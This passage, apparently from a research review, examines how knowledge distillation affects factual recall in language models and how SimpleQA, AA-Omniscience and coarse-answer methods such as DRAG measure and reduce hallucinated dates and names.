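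The table shows percentage accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Standard distillation here gives the text and the teacher equal weight (α = 0.5). Switch Distillation is the team's own method.

| Stage | Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | Text only | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 40.4 |
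| | Standard distillation | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 57.8 |
| | Switch Distillation | 54.9 | 24.6 | 8.4 | 69.7 |
| After post-training | Text only | 53.3 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 67.0 |
| | Standard distillation | 51.9 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 76.2 |
| | Switch Distillation | 53.6 | 22.7 | 8.2 | 79.8 |

Distillation greatly improved mathematics and slightly reduced factual recall. Post-training, which was the same for every copy, then removed most of the factual gap.

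The gap exists because teachers are more certain about the next step of a calculation than about the next word of a web page. Suppose the text says that Racim was born in June, and the teacher gives "June" a probability of only 10%. Training on the text alone pushes the student's probability for "June" towards 100%. Training with equal weight on the text and the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%. For the facts the teacher was least certain about, the team measured a training signal about half as strong as with text alone.

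By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least certain about. Most of the facts it still had to learn were therefore ones the teacher helped with least. For students that started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also compares models of equal size. Distilled students reproduced 2.4 times less of their training text word for word than ordinary fine-tuned models on one collection of web pages, and 2.1 times less on Wikipedia text. This weaker memorisation is consistent with slower learning of facts, although reciting a passage is different from knowing a fact such as a birthday.

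Neither result shows that distillation makes a student guess more. The OLMo-2 tests report only accuracy. A student that learned its teacher's uncertainty might even be easier to train to decline to answer.

### Methods reported to improve factuality

Switch Distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for only the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain, and on the text for the rest. Replacing these probabilities with the teacher's top choice raised average factual recall after mid-training from 29.3% to 30.6%, just above the 30.3% for text alone, but made reasoning worse.

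In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that training should use more of the teacher's uncertainty. Ordinary training treats one next word as right and all others as wrong, even when several would do. The researchers believe this makes models overconfident. They fine-tuned three student models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with and without a larger teacher's probabilities, then had them summarise news articles.

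On short BBC summaries, the share that an automatic checker found consistent with the article rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points at each student's best setting. On a second measure, Llama 2 did slightly worse with the teacher. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs. A model can also summarize an article faithfully without knowing anything about its subject, so the results are weak evidence about closed-book questions.

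Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, vary the training method depending on whether the teacher or the student is more confident. The student learns to cover all the answers to which the teacher gives a high probability when the teacher is more confident, and to concentrate on a few of them when the student is. The full version also skips some training steps in which the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student isn't.

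GPT-5-Mini then scored the factuality of the students' answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 100. The confidence-based rule scored best in three of five teacher–student pairs. With the smallest student, it averaged 21.0, compared with 16.7 for standard distillation and 19.5 for the best alternative. With the highest-scoring student, it averaged 33.8, below the best alternative's 35.3.

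Even 35 is a low score, and none of the tests used short factual questions. For birthdays, the rule could backfire. If a teacher's probabilities are spread over several months, concentrating on a few of them could make the student confident in a month that was only a guess by the teacher. One variant includes a term that makes the student more confident when the teacher is less certain. That may help with fluent instructions, but the student shouldn't become more confident about a date that neither model has learned.

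### Distilled models and models of the same size

Most distilled models are small, and small models store fewer facts whether or not they were distilled. Comparing a distilled student with its larger teacher therefore can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. That requires comparing the student with an undistilled model of the same size, which few studies of short factual questions do.

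*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest set of such pairs. The distilled models in the table learned from step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model. Each cell gives the original model's accuracy in per cent, followed by the distilled model's.

| Original model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
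| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the ten comparisons, most steeply for the smallest model. But the students also changed from answering directly to reasoning at length, so the table can't separate the teacher's effect from that of the new style. Some models that learned to reason by trial and error, without a teacher, also lost accuracy, including one that fell from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1, whose training combined worked examples with trial and error, improved on both tests.

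Yao and colleagues found that after models were trained only on a teacher's reasoning, their probabilities matched their accuracy less well than before. The models' internal activity also carried less information about whether an answer was right. If this holds generally, distillation could weaken the signal that a student model needs to decline a question instead of guessing.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The distilled models hallucinated much more often on TruthfulQA and two other tests. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on these tests, which again suggests reasoning training could be responsible. None of the three tests measures recall of long-tail facts.

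*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and failed afterwards. Invented facts were most common on questions that depend on knowledge. The student typically still gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts, so it hadn't lost the fact completely, but it gave a wrong answer more often. The paper attributes this to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. It examines only failures, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

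Checking a teacher's final answers doesn't remove every false detail from its text. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), an automatic check of reasoning that led to correct answers classified up to 55% of the sentences as hallucinated, depending on the model. After training on such statements, the models were more likely to repeat them, even when they could abstain. These models learned from their own text, but a student that learns from a teacher's reasoning could pick up false details in the same way.

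None of these same-size comparisons separates wrong answers from abstentions on short factual questions. A distilled model that scores 4% on SimpleQA may have made up answers to the other 96% of questions or declined to answer most of them. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report which of a teacher's abilities a student has lost, even if the student's main score matches the teacher's. For birthdays, that would mean training two models of the same size on the same questions, one with the teacher's dates and one without, and counting how often each is right, is wrong or declines to answer.

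## Wrong and withheld answers on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count wrong answers and abstentions separately, so their results can show whether small models guess more often than large ones or just store fewer facts.

### How trainers wrote the SimpleQA questions

OpenAI wanted SimpleQA's questions to be hard for models but easy to grade. Wei and colleagues asked human trainers to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would never change. Each question had to specify how detailed the answer should be. The trainers wrote "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where", because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both true answers to where Barack and Michelle Obama met. The test therefore gives no credit for a true answer that is less specific than the question requires.

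Bang and colleagues describe the questions as generated by language models, but ChatGPT only checked them for rule violations and lightly reworded them.

For each question, a trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and the team dropped it if the two trainers' answers disagreed. Dates make up 32.8% of the reference answers, names of people 24.1% and numbers 15.3%, so most wrong answers on SimpleQA are hallucinated specifics.

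As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. ChatGPT, which also grades the models' answers, marked 56 of the trainer's answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that ChatGPT had misgraded 15. Another 28 were due to faults in the questions, which suggests that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Six answers contradicted the source the trainer cited, and seven were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year.

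The grading of those seven answers doesn't fit the written definition, under which a correct year in place of a full date is "not attempted" because it contradicts nothing. Here ChatGPT marked such answers incorrect, and Wei and colleagues agreed. In the marking instructions' own examples, if the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha", a bare "Malia" is incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other daughter is "not attempted". A bare "1879" could therefore get either grade, and a model would be safer adding that it doesn't know the day.

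### The F-score

SimpleQA's summary score combines two percentages. One is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the other is the share of its attempted answers that are right. Their harmonic mean is the *F-score*:

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. So does a cautious model that gets only 19% of all questions right, if about 80% of its attempts are correct.

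Wei and colleagues admit a flaw in this score, which Adam Kalai pointed out to them: a model always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. For most models the threshold is much lower. Attempting one more question with a probability *q* of being right adds 2*q* to the top of the fraction on average, and 1 to the bottom. That raises the F-score whenever *q* is greater than F/2, so the models that know least have the most incentive to guess. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right, and GPT-4o-mini, with 8.6%, from any with more than about 4.3%.

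A fixed penalty for wrong answers removes this loophole and can change the ranking. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, at 35.0%, but deducting one point for each wrong answer puts it ahead, at −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and none of the eight models tested came close.

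### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google found that SimpleQA was less varied than it looked. For example, 119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They kept only one question per source page, then removed near-duplicates and 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They then evened out the mix of topics and answer types, because a test with so many questions about dates is unfair to a model that is particularly bad at dates.

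Next they dropped questions on which sources disagreed and corrected reference dates that were more or less precise than the question required. They also set ranges of acceptable answers for numerical questions. For example, the answer key gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738 degrees, but anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, evidently because some answers previously marked wrong fell within them.

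Finally, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 55.6%, still the best of the models they tested. In several earlier steps, they had also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Like the original trainers, they selected for difficulty, so neither version measures how often a model is wrong on the questions people ordinarily ask.

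The new version keeps the three grades and the F-score but changes the marking instructions. To find weak points in the old instructions, Haas and colleagues had the automatic marker grade each answer ten times, with a lot of randomness, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Some of these gave approximate numbers, such as 180 stars an hour where the reference answer was 200. Others were vague. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the series never gives an exact number but that he had been there for a very long time. The reference answer is seven years, and the marker's grades were inconsistent on whether this reply counted as an attempt.

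SimpleQA can't show whether a model saw a fact in training. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reduces this problem by using only answers that Wikipedia supports, and it draws its questions from topics that interest many users. Wikipedia is also one of the sources for about 3,500 of the original SimpleQA questions, so most SimpleQA errors are probably about facts that appeared somewhere in the model's training text.

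### The questions and instructions in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience covers professional knowledge instead of trivia. Its original 6,000 questions span 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of wages in the United States.

An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.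 Every question requires a short, exact answer such as a name, date, number or place.

Models answer without search or documents. They are instructed to give just the answer, or to say that they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A wrong answer on this test is therefore either a guess made against instructions or a false belief that the model had no reason to doubt.

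### "25" for 24.8 and "1.5" for 1.5.0

Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are some of the examples Jackson and colleagues published.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 (energy in coal coke, in million Btu per short ton) | "25" | Partially correct |
| 24.8 | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
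| 1.5.0 (a version of the software library NumPy) | "1.5" | Incorrect |
| 28 (a company's profit in millions of dollars) | "28.1 million" | Partially correct |
| 100 million (a company's earnings) | "100.2 million" | Correct |
| Carl Ginet | Doesn't know, but it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet | Not attempted |

The answers "25" and "1.5" are both coarse, but "25" scores zero while "1.5" loses a point, just as an invented version number would. The grading prompt requires version numbers, section numbers and similar identifiers to match exactly. The stated reason is that the answer is "correct but incomplete", which is close to the prompt's own definition of a partially correct answer. The two examples about company finances are also inconsistent with each other, since both answers are slightly more precise than the reference.

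In the Carl Ginet example, the model names two philosophers, one of them wrong, but is not penalized because it first says that it doesn't know. Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer that offers several possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters is incorrect, even though one of the pairs is right.

Coarse answers seem to have been rare on AA-Omniscience, even though most of them were safe. In the first round of tests, one model attempted only 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%. The model at 42% was almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. That would leave about 4% with partially correct answers. If Haiku had attempted 65%, it would have had to give partially correct answers to about 27% of the questions, which is hard to believe.

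### Separating ignorance from guessing

With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* again standing for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The AA-Omniscience score runs from −100 to 100 and is above zero only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. Guessing raises a model's expected score when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A partially correct answer scores the same as "I don't know".

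The hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), covers only the questions the model didn't get right. Multiplying it by the share of such questions gives the share of all questions that the model got wrong:

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

This gives 0.84 × 0.26, or about 22%, for Haiku and 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, for GPT-5. The table gives the share of wrong answers for every combination of the two models' factors, to show how much each factor matters.

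| | Haiku's hallucination rate (26%) | GPT-5's hallucination rate (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's accuracy (16%) | 22% | 68% |
| GPT-5's accuracy (39%) | 16% | 49% |

If GPT-5 had Haiku's hallucination rate, it would give about two-thirds fewer wrong answers. Haiku would give only about a quarter fewer if it had GPT-5's accuracy, so the difference in guessing matters far more here than the difference in knowledge. This calculation is simplified, because a real model that guessed less would also lose some correct answers.

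Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index at launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Its accuracy was 36% and its hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues also reported, was 48%, so it got about 31% of the questions wrong. Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy of 39%, had a hallucination rate of 64%, and scored just above zero. GPT-5's figures give a score of about −10, and Haiku's give about −6. Haiku had a low hallucination rate, but its accuracy was still too low for its right answers to outnumber its wrong ones. It would have needed an accuracy of about 21% to break even.

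The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Whether small models guess more

Among models whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate didn't consistently fall. Two smaller Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, had better index scores than other models of similar size and some larger ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which had a hallucination rate of 51%, beat larger versions of Kimi K2.

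An index score depends on both how much a model knows and how often it guesses, so the Nvidia results don't prove that those two models guessed less. The evidence is clearer for Haiku, whose hallucination rate of 26% was the lowest of any model at launch. The larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from the same family, had a rate of 48%.

arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) collects later figures from the original version of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. These numbers come second-hand from a personal blog, and the models come from different companies. They show that a very large model can guess almost every time, but not that its size is the reason.

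Models from one developer are fairer to compare because their training is usually more alike. SimpleQA's launch results include three such families. The table's last column applies AA-Omniscience's definition, dividing wrong answers by all answers that weren't correct. SimpleQA has no "partially correct" grade, so the rest of that group are all "not attempted".

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
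|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 84 |

In each family, the largest model answered far more questions correctly than the smallest. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it declined a smaller share than the smallest model did in two families and about the same share in the third. Claude 3 Opus gave over four times as many right answers as Claude 3 Haiku, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both answered almost every question, so GPT-4o-mini's extra errors came almost entirely from its more limited knowledge. o1-mini declined three times as many questions as o1-preview but still gave more wrong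 answers, because there were many more questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Wei and colleagues found that the larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave confidence figures that matched their accuracy better than their mini versions did, although all four models overstated their confidence. Despite being better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o declined about as few questions, just 1.0%.

These seven models date from 2024 and come from only two developers, but they are enough to disprove a general rule that smaller models guess more. Rates differ much more between developers than within families. The highest rate among these Claude models is 48%, and the lowest among the OpenAI models is 69%.

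### Standings in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, which developers could have used for training. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and renamed the index the "Net Score". Most models score lower on the new set, so the results aren't comparable with those from 2025.

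At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed the following three models at the top. The page gives only the leaders on each measure. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others with the formulas above, and are less exact because the published numbers are rounded. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy was at most the third-highest score, 66%. The limits on its other two figures are calculated from that.

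| Model | Net Score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 48 | at most 66% | at most about 53% | at most about 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, but it ranked first because it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

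Gemini 4 Argon, an older Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It wasn't among the top three on Net Score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It must have been neither right nor wrong on at least half the questions, mostly because it declined or gave a partial answer. Command A+ had the third-lowest rate, 14%.

Hallucination rates among leading models ranged from 4% to nearly 70%. Claude models had the three lowest rates in 2025, but a year later Claude Fable 5.1 guessed far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

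### Weaknesses of the scores

GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the questions in the original AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour GPT-5 and related models, and suggest using several models in future. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but its hallucination rate of 81% suggests that any such advantage didn't help it abstain when it couldn't answer correctly. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

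The marking also depends on a model. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human markers better than the alternatives they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the marking of AA-Omniscience and two other tests to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores changed by less than a point on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. This suggests the switch had little effect, though hallucination rates could have changed more than the index did.

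A model that answers "I don't know" to everything gets an Omniscience Index of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem in practice, since no model declined more than 58% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. But any guess with more than a one-in-three chance of being right would also be worthwhile.

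The hallucination rate has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. A less obvious weakness is that its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, shrinks as a model learns. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 25/75, or 33%. After more training, it correctly answers 20 of the questions it had declined, and its other answers stay the same. Its rate rises to 25/55, or 45%, even though it has become more useful and made no new mistakes.

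This affects comparisons between large and small models. GPT-5's 81% is a share of the 61% of questions it didn't get right, while Haiku's 26% is a share of a different, larger group. A model that knows more has a smaller denominator, which can account for part of its higher rate. But this can't explain the whole difference between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, because Opus also gave more wrong answers in total. A fairer test of guessing would compare two models only on the questions that neither can answer.

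The shrinking denominator also distorts the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 points out of 100 and avoiding hallucinations for another 5. If Fable 5.1, with 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, replaced one "I don't know" with a correct answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, so it would lose 0.11 points there and its overall score would fall by about 0.01 points.

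## Answering with a year instead of a day

When a question asks for a full birth date, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience give the correct year alone no more credit than "I don't know", so their scores can't show how much a model would gain by leaving out a day it is unsure of. A few experiments test this directly by accepting true answers at several levels of detail.

Researchers once worried that language models' answers were too vague. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) objected to sentences such as "Paris is located on the earth", which are true but uninformative. When they compared pairs of true answers, such as Ontario and Canada for the location of Toronto, BERT, GPT-2 and similar models gave the more specific answer the higher probability only about 60% of the time. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT was giving a different full date each time it answered a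 question about Mark Bils's birthday.

### Questions with several right answers

ChatGPT's dates for Bils had the right year, but a test that accepts only "December 1, 1958" also marks "1958" wrong, so a model gains nothing by giving just the part it knows. To fix this, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a test of 12,452 questions, each with a list of true answers ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The questions ask only about places, people and organisations, not dates.

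Google's PaLM 2-L model wrote the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a database of facts. When the researchers checked 124 questions by hand, every answer was true, but about 6% of the examples were generic and 9% were in the wrong order.

The test has two measures. Accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches anything on the list. Informativeness gives the answer in position *i* a mark of

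e^(−λ(*i* − 1))

where λ sets how quickly the marks fall. If λ is 0.5, the finest answer earns 1, the next 0.61 and the third 0.37. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0.

An automatic similarity score is no substitute for these lists. When Yona and colleagues tried one, answers that matched the most specific reference answer averaged 0.83, correct but coarser answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26. The score could therefore hardly distinguish a correct coarse answer, such as "London" when the reference answer was the Barbican Centre, from a wrong one.

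### What several attempts have in common

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce coarse answers, called *Decoding with Response Aggregation*, or DRAG. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. DRAG then uses a second prompt to get the most specific answer consistent with all the attempts, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. In one example in that prompt, Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become Germany. More attempts or more randomness generally lead to coarser answers.

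Accuracy with DRAG was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the marking accepted coarse answers than when it required the finest one. Both scores are for the same answers, so the difference doesn't measure DRAG's improvement over ordinary answering. Accepting coarse answers raised the score for ordinary answering by only about 5 points because few of those answers were coarse.

The next table compares the methods more directly, using approximate results per 100 questions for the medium-sized PaLM 2. The first column of figures is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

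| Method | Right, finest level | Right, coarser | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 39 | 5 | 36 | 20 |
| DRAG | 37 | 20 | 36 | 7 |

DRAG gave about as many wrong answers as the prompt that allowed abstention, but it gave correct, less specific answers to many questions that the other method left unanswered.

Under strict marking, DRAG's accuracy fell steeply as the subjects' Wikipedia pages became less popular, but it levelled off when coarse answers counted. Yona and colleagues concluded that models know something about obscure people, only in less detail. They also warned that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, so part of that apparent knowledge may come from the name in the question.

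### Training a model on its own agreement

DRAG needs many attempts at every question. Ellinger and Groh tried to train models to give the shared answer in a single attempt. They used four models from late 2025 and 2026: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The questions covered the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of vital articles.

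The researchers first had each model answer every training question 20 times. The training target was the most specific date or place that at least 16 answers supported. If the answers named different days in 1879, for example, the target was "1879". If at least 16 answers contained a usable date or place but agreed on nothing, the target was "I don't know". The researchers then reworded the model's own sentences to state the target and trained the model on them. They also added 69 to 85 questions from GRANOLA-EQ about founders, creators and similar subjects. For these, the target was the most specific true answer that the model reliably rated above 20 wrong ones.

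The first five rows of the table break down each model's date targets by level. The last row gives the share of all each model's targets, including those for places, that were "I don't know".

| Target | LFM 1.2B | Ministral 3B | Qwen 9B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| Month | 5% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
| Year | 34% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| Decade | 16% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
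| Century | 40% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| "I don't know" (share of all targets) | 21% | 20% | 9% | 2% |

Larger models' answers agreed with each other at finer levels of detail, but this agreement wasn't always a better sign that the answers were correct. On questions held back for tuning, Gemma's date targets would have averaged 0.26 on Ellinger and Groh's scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Ministral and 0.16 for LFM. For example, all 20 of Gemma's answers put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, but he was born in 1893.

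Ellinger and Groh also checked whether any extra training on the model's own sentences would help. When they trained LFM to repeat single answers at their original level of detail, its accuracy on dates fell from 13.8% to 12.9%. Training on shared answers to the same questions raised it to 58.2%.

### The price of a coarser date

On Ellinger and Groh's scale, a correct date earns between 1 for the day and 0.18 for the century, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention scores 0. They mark places in the same way, starting from 1,092 possible cities. A correct answer that leaves *n* of them earns

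log(1,092 / *n*) / log(1,092)

A correct country leaves 32 cities on average, so it earns about 0.50. A continent earns 0.18 and a region 0.80.

Because a wrong answer loses one point, a coarse answer, which earns less than a fine one when correct, has to be right more often to be worth giving. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and earns *m* points when it is, its average score is *pm* − (1 − *p*). That is above zero only when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*).

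| Level | Mark if correct | Chance of being right needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

The simplest way to make answers coarser is to cut every date to the same level of detail. Ellinger and Groh did this with the untrained models' answers and chose the level that scored best for each model. They chose it using the test results, so these figures are the best a fixed cut could achieve. Correct coarse answers count toward accuracy here.

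| Model | Level of the cut | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average mark before | Average mark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B | Century | 13.8% | 87.1% | −0.74 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3B | Year | 38.4% | 74.5% | −0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 9B | Year | 61.0% | 84.0% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 31B | Year | 50.0% | 83.3% | −0.03 | 0.30 |

Cutting Ministral's answers to just the year nearly doubled its accuracy without adding any knowledge, because for about 36% of the questions its original answer had the right year but the wrong day or month.

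LFM's average mark ended up barely above what it would have scored by declining every question, even though its rise looks more impressive. A correct century gets a mark of 0.18, so the 87.1% of answers that were correct add 0.157 to the average and the 12.9% that were wrong subtract 0.129, leaving only about 0.03. A reader who asks for a birthday and gets "the 19th century" learns little and still has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being misled.

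### Training, sampling and prompting compared

Cutting every date to the same level also removes days that a model has right. Training should in principle do better, because it lets the model choose how specific to be on each question. After training, Ministral still gave Judy Garland's full birth date, June 10, 1922, which is correct. Gemma originally said that the film director David Lean died on April 20, 1991. After training it said "April 1991", which is correct because he died on April 16.

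Ellinger and Groh's scores with and without the penalty make it possible to calculate how often each model was wrong or gave no answer. The table gives percentages for dates.

| Model | Version | Right at any level | Wrong | No answer | Average mark of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B | Original | 14 | 86 | 1 | 0.87 |
| | Trained | 56 | 14 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3B | Original | 38 | 61 | 0 | 0.98 |
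| | Trained | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 9B | Original | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0.97 |
| | Trained | 70 | 19 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 31B | Original | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.92 |
| | Trained | 63 | 36 | 2 | 0.82 |

Wrong dates became less common in every model, especially the two smallest, partly because the models gave coarser answers and partly because the three smaller ones also learned to decline. When the researchers left the "I don't know" examples out of LFM's training in a preliminary test, accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 79%, but the average mark fell from 0.08 to 0.01.

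They also compared training against DRAG and against two prompts. One prompt allowed the model to output "IDK" if it wasn't certain. The other asked for "a broader answer rather than guessing", with "I don't know" as a last resort. The next table shows average scores. Declining every question would score 0.

| Questions | Method | LFM 1.2B | Ministral 3B | Qwen 9B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
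| Dates | No instruction | −0.74 | −0.24 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| | "IDK" prompt | −0.71 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| | Prompt for a broader answer | −0.74 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| | DRAG | −0.36 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| | Best fixed cut | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| | Training | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Places | No instruction | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| | "IDK" prompt | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
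| | Prompt for a broader answer | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| | DRAG | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| | Best fixed cut | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| | Training | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

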